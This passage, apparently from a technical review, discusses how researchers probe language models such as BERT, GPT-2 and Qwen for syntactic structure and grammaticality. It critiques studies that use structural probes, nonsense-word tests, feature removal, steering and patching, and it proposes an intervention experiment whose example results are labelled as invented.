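Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, used such sentences to test probes that reconstruct parse trees, which show how the words of a sentence depend on one another. They added endings such as "-s" and "-ed" to invented, English-sounding words, then used these to replace words of the same part of speech in real sentences. The correct tree stays the same, so a probe that relied only on syntax should do equally well on both versions.

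They trained the probes on representations of normal sentences from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. One type of probe predicted the tree itself, and its share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 points on the nonsense sentences. For BERT, this probe still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that used only each word's identity and position.

The other type predicted how many links separate each pair of words. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell measured its success by the correlation between predicted and actual distances. They compared it with a baseline that always predicts the most typical tree for a sentence of that length, whatever its words.

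| Model | Lead over the baseline, normal sentences | Lead over the baseline, nonsense sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 |

GPT-2 did worse on the nonsense sentences than a rule that links each word to its neighbour. The researchers don't conclude that these models lack syntax, because the probes had learned from normal text, where meaning is a useful clue, and might have done better after training on nonsense. The list of invented words was too short to test this.

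If a test uses nonsense words, a lower score might reflect their unfamiliar tokens more than the loss of meaning. Chervenak avoids this problem in *The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron* by using real words that rarely occur together. For example, "The chef baked the tastiest pizza" becomes "The desk considered the sincerest airplane".

On 500 such sentences, the share of links that a probe for BERT identified correctly fell from 76% to 52%. On 68 sentences that two human raters had judged to have the same structure as the originals, it fell from 78% to 57%. These drops are larger than the one Hall Maudslay and Cotterell found for BERT with nonsense words, from 79% to 67%. So unfamiliar tokens probably don't fully explain the lower scores, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different sentences and types of probe.

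These percentages don't apply to grammaticality probes, which have a different task. Li and Kim plan to test their own probes on nonsense words. Paired accuracy would be a good measure for this because both sentences in a pair would contain the same strange words. With a fixed threshold, the probes might instead reject every sentence because of its vocabulary.

### Crossing word order with meaning

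Several rival explanations make different predictions when researchers vary word order and meaning independently. *Probing LLM-brain alignment when structure dissociates from statistics* (Zhao and Brennan, 2025) describes an experiment that does this, with 80 items in each of six conditions. The intact sentences below are examples from the paper, and the shuffled ones illustrate the corresponding conditions.

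| Words | Intact | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Bright colorful flowers bloom richly | Bloom colorful richly bright flowers |
| Implausible | Colorless green ideas sleep furiously | Sleep green furiously colorless ideas |
| Nonsense | Rupe sleen althes rore smountly | Rore sleen smountly rupe althes |

The researchers matched every condition except the intact normal sentences for probability under GPT-2 XL. A probe for overall probability should therefore separate intact from shuffled sentences only in the first row. Only the intact normal sentences make sense, so a probe for coherent meaning should also succeed only in that row. A probe for familiar word pairs should do much better in the first row than in the third, where hardly any pair is familiar. A grammaticality probe should separate intact from shuffled sentences in every row.

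In a pilot analysis, Zhao and Brennan found that the hidden states of a smaller GPT-2 model reliably distinguish intact from shuffled sentences in all conditions, though their poster gives no scores. The result seems to count against probability and coherence as complete explanations. But all three of the intact examples end in "-ly", so if most of the other intact sentences do too, a probe could succeed by checking the ending of the last word.

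A stronger version of the experiment would train a probe on normal sentences with many different structures and test it on the implausible and nonsense ones. A probe that had learned to recognize an ending or a familiar phrase would then be less likely to succeed.

A method that doesn't use probes also provides some evidence about nonsense words. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) gave six models ten labelled examples and asked them to judge a new sentence. Some sets of sentences followed the rules of English, Italian or Japanese, while others followed artificial rules based on counting, such as inserting "doesn't" as the fifth word.

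The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the correct answer and selected the top 1% for each set of rules. The selected neurons overlapped much more between two sets of natural rules than between a natural and an artificial set. The neurons selected for natural rules also significantly influenced judgements about sentences made of nonsense words, which suggests that their role doesn't depend on familiar words or coherent meaning.

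However, this study covers a narrow range of errors. For the natural rules, the researchers made every ungrammatical sentence by swapping the last two words of a grammatical one, as in "a woman reads chapter a". Their English examples of these errors all end in an article, so a model could learn from the ten labelled examples to check only the last word. The same neurons might then serve several sets of natural rules because the sets share this clue.

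## Testing whether the signal reflects structure that the model uses

A probe produces only one number per sentence, even if it transfers to new rules and its scores don't depend on probability or plausibility. A low score for "The key to the cabinets are on the table" doesn't show whether the model has connected "key" with the verb, or whether later layers use the information the probe detects.

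Researchers therefore use other methods to look for sentence structure, and they edit hidden states to test for use.

### Reading a tree from hidden states

A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "The key to the cabinets works", the tree links "key" to "works", "to" to "key", "cabinets" to "to", and each "the" to its noun. "Cabinets" is next to "works" in the sentence but three links from it in the tree, while "key" is one link away.

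John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe in 2019 to test whether hidden states reflect these distances. It works as follows:

1. For each training sentence, count the links d(i, j) on the path between every pair of words i and j.
2. Find the matrix B that makes ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² as close as possible to d(i, j) on average, where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two words' hidden states.
3. For a new sentence, compute this squared distance for every pair of words, then connect all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance.
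4. Compare the result with the correct tree. The score is the share of correct links that the probe recovers.

The probe uses squared distances because they can exactly match the distances between words in a tree. If every link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them.

A high score can hide the error that matters most, as the example sentence shows.

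| Predicted tree | Correct links | Score | Links "key" to "works"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to its neighbour | 3 of 5 | 60% | No |
| Correct, except that "works" is linked to "cabinets" | 4 of 5 | 80% | No |
| Correct | 5 of 5 | 100% | Yes |

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether models do better on BLiMP when syntax trees are easier to recover from their internal representations. They fitted structural probes and two variants to 32 models with up to eight billion parameters. The structural probe's score accounted for about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy between models, which was not statistically significant. The score from a variant that also predicts which word in each link depends on the other accounted for none of it.

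In separate analyses of each grammatical phenomenon, only reflexive pronouns showed a significant relationship. Even that may be due to chance, because a control probe that measured similarity of word meaning also predicted accuracy on one phenomenon, irregular verb forms. The overall result is also limited because most of the models scored between about 78% and 86% on BLiMP, which left little variation to predict.

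The researchers then examined individual pairs in four difficult datasets, two on subject–verb agreement and two on gaps left by question words. For example, in the grammatical sentence "The guests who conceal every waiter donate", the important link joins "guests" to "donate". The researchers checked whether the probe found this link and whether the model gave the sentence a higher probability than the version with "donates". In three of the four datasets, the two results matched in only 40% to 60% of pairs for most models.

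That is roughly what chance would produce. If the probe finds the link in 60% of sentences and the model chooses correctly in 70% of pairs, the two results would match in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of cases even if they were unrelated.

This failure to predict behaviour shows that a good structural-probe score is poor evidence that a model will choose correctly on minimal pairs. Agarwal and colleagues argue that it also makes it unnecessary to ask whether models use the trees that probes recover. That goes too far, partly because the probe examines a hidden state that the model computes only after predicting the word. In a GPT-style model, the probability of "donate" depends on the hidden state at "waiter", the word before it, but the probe looks for the link in the hidden state at "donate". The model could have used the subject's number correctly without forming a link that the probe could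 find there, or the link could have formed too late to affect the prediction.

### Trees in a model trained on shuffled sentences

A structural probe might succeed just by learning which words tend to go together, and tests with nonsense words have shown that such probes rely partly on meaning. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) applied a structural probe to the RoBERTa version trained on fully shuffled sentences, which gave the model hardly any evidence about word order. The probe recovered at most 9.3% of the links in newspaper sentences, compared with 81.5% for BERT and 76% to 79% for four other models trained on normal text.

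The size of the drop is surprising. In a random tree over n words, any two words have a 2/n chance of being linked, so a random tree for a 21-word sentence would recover 9.5% of the links. The probe did no better than this, even though the shuffled model receives each word's position as input and linking each word to its neighbour would recover roughly half the links in English newspaper text. The probe's score was just as low at the embedding layer, which contains each word's identity and position before the model has processed them.

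The result fits the view that co-occurrence alone does not produce readable trees, but a technical fault could produce the same score. Vigneaux and colleagues didn't include a RoBERTa model trained on normal text, which would have helped to rule out such a fault.

Their results for normal models are more informative about what the probe recovers. Accuracy varied greatly between types of link. It was high for fixed expressions such as "up to" and low for links between clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". For BERT, three properties of a type of link accounted for 74% of the variation: the average distance between the two words, how much that distance varied, and how diverse the words at the head of the link were. The probe did worse when the distance was long or the head words were diverse.

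A general representation of syntax should depend less on such details. Vigneaux and colleagues suggest that models may learn some of the easiest links by detecting short word sequences. They also say nobody has yet proved that models use the trees these probes detect. Their study doesn't conflict with that of Agarwal and colleagues, because it measures how readable the trees are, while Agarwal and colleagues test whether readability predicts a model's choices.

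### Disturbing phrases and replacing content

Another way to look for structure is to reorder a sentence and measure how much the model's hidden states change. In *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021) did this with pretrained models. They swapped neighbouring words from the same phrase or from different phrases, and longer stretches of words that did or did not form phrases.

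Swapping two neighbouring words in "The old key opens the cabinets" can produce "The key old opens the cabinets", which keeps the first three words together as a group, or "The old opens key the cabinets", which moves the verb into the middle of that group. Both swaps break three neighbouring pairs, so if the second moves the hidden states further, the number of broken pairs can't explain the difference.

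Alleman and colleagues concluded that phrase structure affects how much the hidden states change, and that later layers are sensitive to larger parts of the sentence. A yes-or-no grammaticality probe could not show this, because both reorderings are ungrammatical. However, words in the same phrase also tend to predict each other better than words in different phrases, so the two kinds of swap can differ in how familiar the broken sequences were, even when they break the same number of sequences. The results also come from older models and would need to be repeated on current ones.

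The opposite approach keeps the structure and changes the content. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of word classes but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They ran these through DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

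For each word-class sequence, they averaged the vectors of many sentences with that sequence. Differences in meaning should largely cancel out, leaving what the sentences have in common. To represent each sentence's meaning, they averaged the vectors of its translations into six languages. They then removed the part of a sentence's vector that pointed along one of these averages, and tested whether a linear classifier could identify the word-class sequence and whether the sentence's paraphrase was among the three closest candidates. The table shows accuracy at the best layer.

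| Removed from each sentence | Identify the word-class sequence | Find the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Average for its own word-class sequence | 10% | 90% |
| Average for another word-class sequence | 81% | 85% |
| Average for its own meaning | 85% | 66% |
| Average for another meaning | 85% | 83% |

On these tasks, removing one kind of information leaves the other largely intact. The two are less separate on a measure that compares how sentences are arranged relative to their nearest neighbours. On that measure, removing the word-class average also made paraphrases less similar, especially in the middle layers.

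The averages may not capture phrase structure, because a sequence of word classes doesn't show how the words group into phrases. In "She opened the box with a knife", for example, the last three words modify "opened", but in "She opened the box with a lid" they modify "the box". Acevedo and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they checked examples of every sequence and found that each tended to have one structure in practice. That makes the sentences well matched, but a model that recorded only the class of each word could produce the same results. A stronger test would compare sentences that have the same sequence of word classes but different phrase structures.

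### Changing hidden states to test for use

The experiments so far change the input or read the hidden states. To find out whether information affects the output, researchers stop the model partway through its computation, edit a hidden state, and let the later layers continue from the edited version. There are three common edits, where h is the hidden state and u is a direction of length 1:

- Steering adds a multiple of the direction: h′ = h + αu. The researcher chooses the strength α.
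- Removal erases differences along the direction: h′ = h − [(h − μ)·u]u, where μ is the average hidden state. Every edited hidden state then has the same value along u.
- Patching replaces the whole hidden state with one from another sentence.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses the first two to test a direction for the language a model writes in. As a control, it adds random directions scaled to the same length as the steering edit. Any large edit can disrupt a model, so an effect is informative only if the random edits don't also cause it.

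However, random directions are a weak control for removal. Hidden states vary mostly along a few directions, so removing a random direction usually deletes almost nothing. A better control would remove a direction along which the hidden states vary about as much as they do along u.

Two studies show that editing a model's internal representations can change how it uses grammar. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) steered the tense and aspect of generated text, though strong or badly placed edits could change the topic or make the text degenerate. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) edited a representation of verb bias, which is how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another, such as "gave the children presents" over "gave presents to the children". The edits shifted the models' preferences between structures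 as predicted.

Zhou and colleagues also found error signals in the same vectors. These signals could in principle have driven the models' adaptation to recent examples, but they had no causal effect on the models' later output. A probe can read information whether or not the model uses it, so a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads.

The choice of output also matters when researchers steer a model along a grammaticality direction. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), which uses ratings to study general statements, points out a problem with asking the model to rate sentences. A direction found from hidden states recorded just before the model gives a rating may partly represent the number it is about to produce. Steering along that direction could then change the rating without changing how the model assesses the sentence.

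### Searching for features that detect violations

In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) used removal to look for features that detect grammatical errors. They tested GPT-2 small, three Gemma-3 models and two Qwen3.5 models, ranging from 124 million to nine billion parameters. For each model, they used existing sparse autoencoders to break the hidden states at four layers into features.

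They gave each feature a score equal to its average activation on BLiMP's ungrammatical sentences minus its average on the grammatical ones. They then set the highest-scoring features to zero, 15 of them in GPT-2, and measured how the log-probability of each sentence changed. As a control, they did the same with equally many random features. A set of features had to meet three criteria at the same layer:

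1. Removing it makes ungrammatical sentences more probable, and does so more than removing random features.
2. Removing it leaves the probability of grammatical sentences almost unchanged.
3. Removing it affects ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones.

The first criterion was often met, but the second rarely was. The table gives some results for GPT-2. A change of +0.59 makes a sentence about 1.8 times as probable.

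| Phenomenon | Ungrammatical sentences | Grammatical sentences | Ungrammatical, random features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps left by question words | +0.59 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| Words for quantities | +0.44 | +0.13 | −0.05 |
| Omitted nouns | +0.38 | +0.29 | +0.03 |
| Subject–verb agreement | +0.26 | +0.23 | −0.02 |
| Agreement within noun phrases | +0.19 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Islands | −0.80 | −0.73 | −0.02 |

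Only one phenomenon met all three criteria with statistical significance, and only in GPT-2. Hardy and Padó conclude that the models contain information about violations, but that it cannot be cleanly separated from more general information about the sentence.

The formula for the third criterion doesn't match its description. It compares the probabilities of the two sentences after removal, without subtracting the difference that existed before. As a result, islands pass in GPT-2 even though removal lowered the probability of the ungrammatical sentences more. Agreement within noun phrases fails even though removal raised the probability of the ungrammatical sentences much more than that of the grammatical ones. The results would not support the hypothesis even with a corrected formula, because only 7 of the 78 combinations of model and phenomenon met both of the first two criteria with statistical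 significance.

A more basic problem is that a violation detector could explain only part of a sentence's low probability. In "Many girls insulted herself", the model assigns a low probability to "herself" using the hidden state at "insulted", before any violation has occurred. A feature active at "herself" can affect only the probabilities of later tokens, here the full stop. The model could therefore apply the agreement rule perfectly when predicting the pronoun without any feature that detects violations.

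The selection method may also have picked features that detect particular words. If "herself" occurs more often in the ungrammatical sentences of a dataset, a feature that detects "herself" gets a high score. Removing that feature could affect grammatical sentences that contain the word, which would make the second criterion harder to meet.

These negative results are compatible with the general grammaticality direction that Li and Kim found, because the studies measure different things. A direction can draw on many features or neurons even if none of them responds only to errors. Li and Kim's probes show that the combined signal can be read, while Hardy and Padó tested whether a few features have a selective effect on probability. The causal evidence from Sankaranarayanan and colleagues is compatible with both findings, because the neurons they studied influenced explicit judgements about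 sentences, not the sentences' probabilities.

### Encoded but not decoded

A model might also represent the right structure and still give the wrong answer. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested this with sentences such as "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave". The person leaving is Mary in the first sentence and John in the second. Choosing the nearest noun gives the right answer for "told" but the wrong one for "promised".

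They wrote 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German and compared three measures on each:

- The model's answers, when researchers asked who was leaving or which paraphrase was better.
- An output readout, which takes a hidden state from any layer and applies the calculation that normally turns the last layer's hidden state into token scores.
- A linear probe trained to choose between the two people.

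| Model | Answers | Best output readout | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instruction-tuned | 51% | 67% | 83% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57% | 69% | 81% |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 56% | 60% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 79% | 79% | 100% |

In all seven main models, the probe did at least as well as the readout, and the readout did at least as well as the models' answers. Lu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models encode information they fail to use.

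Some of this ordering comes from how the scores were chosen. The readout and probe scores are for the best layer, and the probe score was also selected from several combinations of words, while the answers' scores involved no such selection. With only 48 sentences, selection can raise a score considerably. If 28 layers were independent, guessing would reach about 64% at the best layer, which makes the small models' readout scores less impressive.

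The probe's task was also easier than its name suggests, because the answer is always the first person for verbs like "promised" and the second for verbs like "told". The probe only has to tell the two kinds of verb apart. Lu and colleagues checked whether it had memorized individual verbs by testing it on verbs that were absent from its training set. For sentences like the one with "promised", the probe's accuracy fell only from 96% to 94% in the 14-billion-parameter model. It fell sharply in the six smaller models. Only the largest model therefore seems to have a general representation of the difference, and even that could represent only the kind of verb, without the model combining the verb with the two names to form a structure.

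For the largest model, the failure to use the information depends on how the researchers tested it. In the paraphrase task, it answered correctly for only 58% of the "promised" type of sentence. When the researchers averaged over both orders of the answer options, it answered correctly for 94% to 96% of them, which leaves almost no gap between what the probe detects and what the model uses. Another scoring method gave 50%. The largest model's gap may therefore reflect a preference for one answer position, although its probe is good. The smaller models have a clear gap, but their probe is doubtful.

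The study's editing experiments are more useful for judging probes. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, steering at any strength along the probe's direction corrected none of the model's 18 wrong answers to questions about "promised" sentences. Patching, which replaced the hidden states at the two names and the final verb with those from another sentence of the same type, did have an effect. At layer 26, the share of errors fixed was 37 percentage points higher when the replacement states came from a sentence the model had answered correctly than when they came from one it had answered wrongly. The probe worked best ten layers earlier, at layer 16. In two models without instruction tuning, patching worked best at or near the probe's best layer.

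Steering may have failed because the model doesn't use the direction that the probe found, or because 48 sentences are too few to estimate a direction accurately. The successful edits of tense and verb bias show that steering can work for other grammatical properties, so the failure here is specific to this probe and task. Lu and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues agree that a probe's success and a model's choices don't always match. But Lu and colleagues compare answers to questions about meaning, while Agarwal and colleagues compare sentence probabilities, so neither study replicates the other.

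### An intervention that could decide the matter

A test of whether a model uses a grammaticality direction has to measure something the direction could affect. At the full stop, the model has already predicted every word of the sentence, so the signal there can influence only the text that follows. Editing the last layer at the full stop affects only the prediction of the next token, because no later layer can pass the change on to later tokens. The direction from Li and Kim's mass-mean method would therefore need to come from a middle layer.

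One possible use of the signal is to anticipate more errors. A text with several mistakes is more likely to contain another, so a model could reasonably become less confident of the correct verb after ungrammatical sentences. The experiment would go as follows:

1. Compute the mass-mean direction θ at the full stop, using errors unrelated to agreement.
2. Give the model three sentences followed by "The keys to the cabinet", and record the margin, log₂ P(are) − log₂ P(is). A margin of 3 means that "are" is eight times as probable as "is".
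3. Check that the margin is lower after three ungrammatical sentences than after three grammatical ones. If it isn't, this test can't show anything about θ.
4. Start again with the grammatical sentences and subtract θ from the hidden state at each of their full stops. This moves the average grammatical sentence exactly to the average ungrammatical one, since μ₁ − θ = μ₀.
5. Repeat with a random direction and with a plausibility direction, both scaled to the length of θ.

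The table shows two invented sets of results.

| Sentences before the test | Edit at the full stops | Margin if the model uses θ | Margin if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | None | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Ungrammatical | None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Grammatical | Subtract θ | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Ungrammatical | Add θ | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Grammatical | Random direction | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Grammatical | Plausibility direction | 2.9 | 3.0 |
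| Grammatical | Patch from ungrammatical sentences | 2.2 | 2.2 |

In the third column, subtracting θ reproduces most of the effect of real errors, adding it reverses most of that effect, and the control edits have almost no effect. This pattern would support the claim that the model uses the direction. Finding the same pattern with other rules in the test sentence would show that the effect isn't limited to agreement.

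The results in the last column would refute the claim for this purpose. Real errors change the model's expectations, and patching shows that the hidden states at the full stops carry the relevant information. But changing those states along the probe's direction, θ, has no effect, so the model must be using something else in them. If patching had no effect either, the information might be reaching the later sentence through other words, and the lack of effect from θ would be weaker evidence against the claim.

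To test whether the model uses sentence structure to choose a verb, researchers have to edit the hidden states before the verb, since even the supportive result would not show this. In "The key to the cabinets", they could replace the hidden state at "key" with the one at "keys" from the plural version, at an early layer where the last word does not yet carry the subject's number. A model that uses the link between subject and verb should switch its preference from "is" to "are". Replacing "cabinets" with "cabinet" in the same way should have little effect. The same edits to "Beside the cabinets, the key", where the subject is the second noun, would test whether the model simply makes the verb agree with the first noun.
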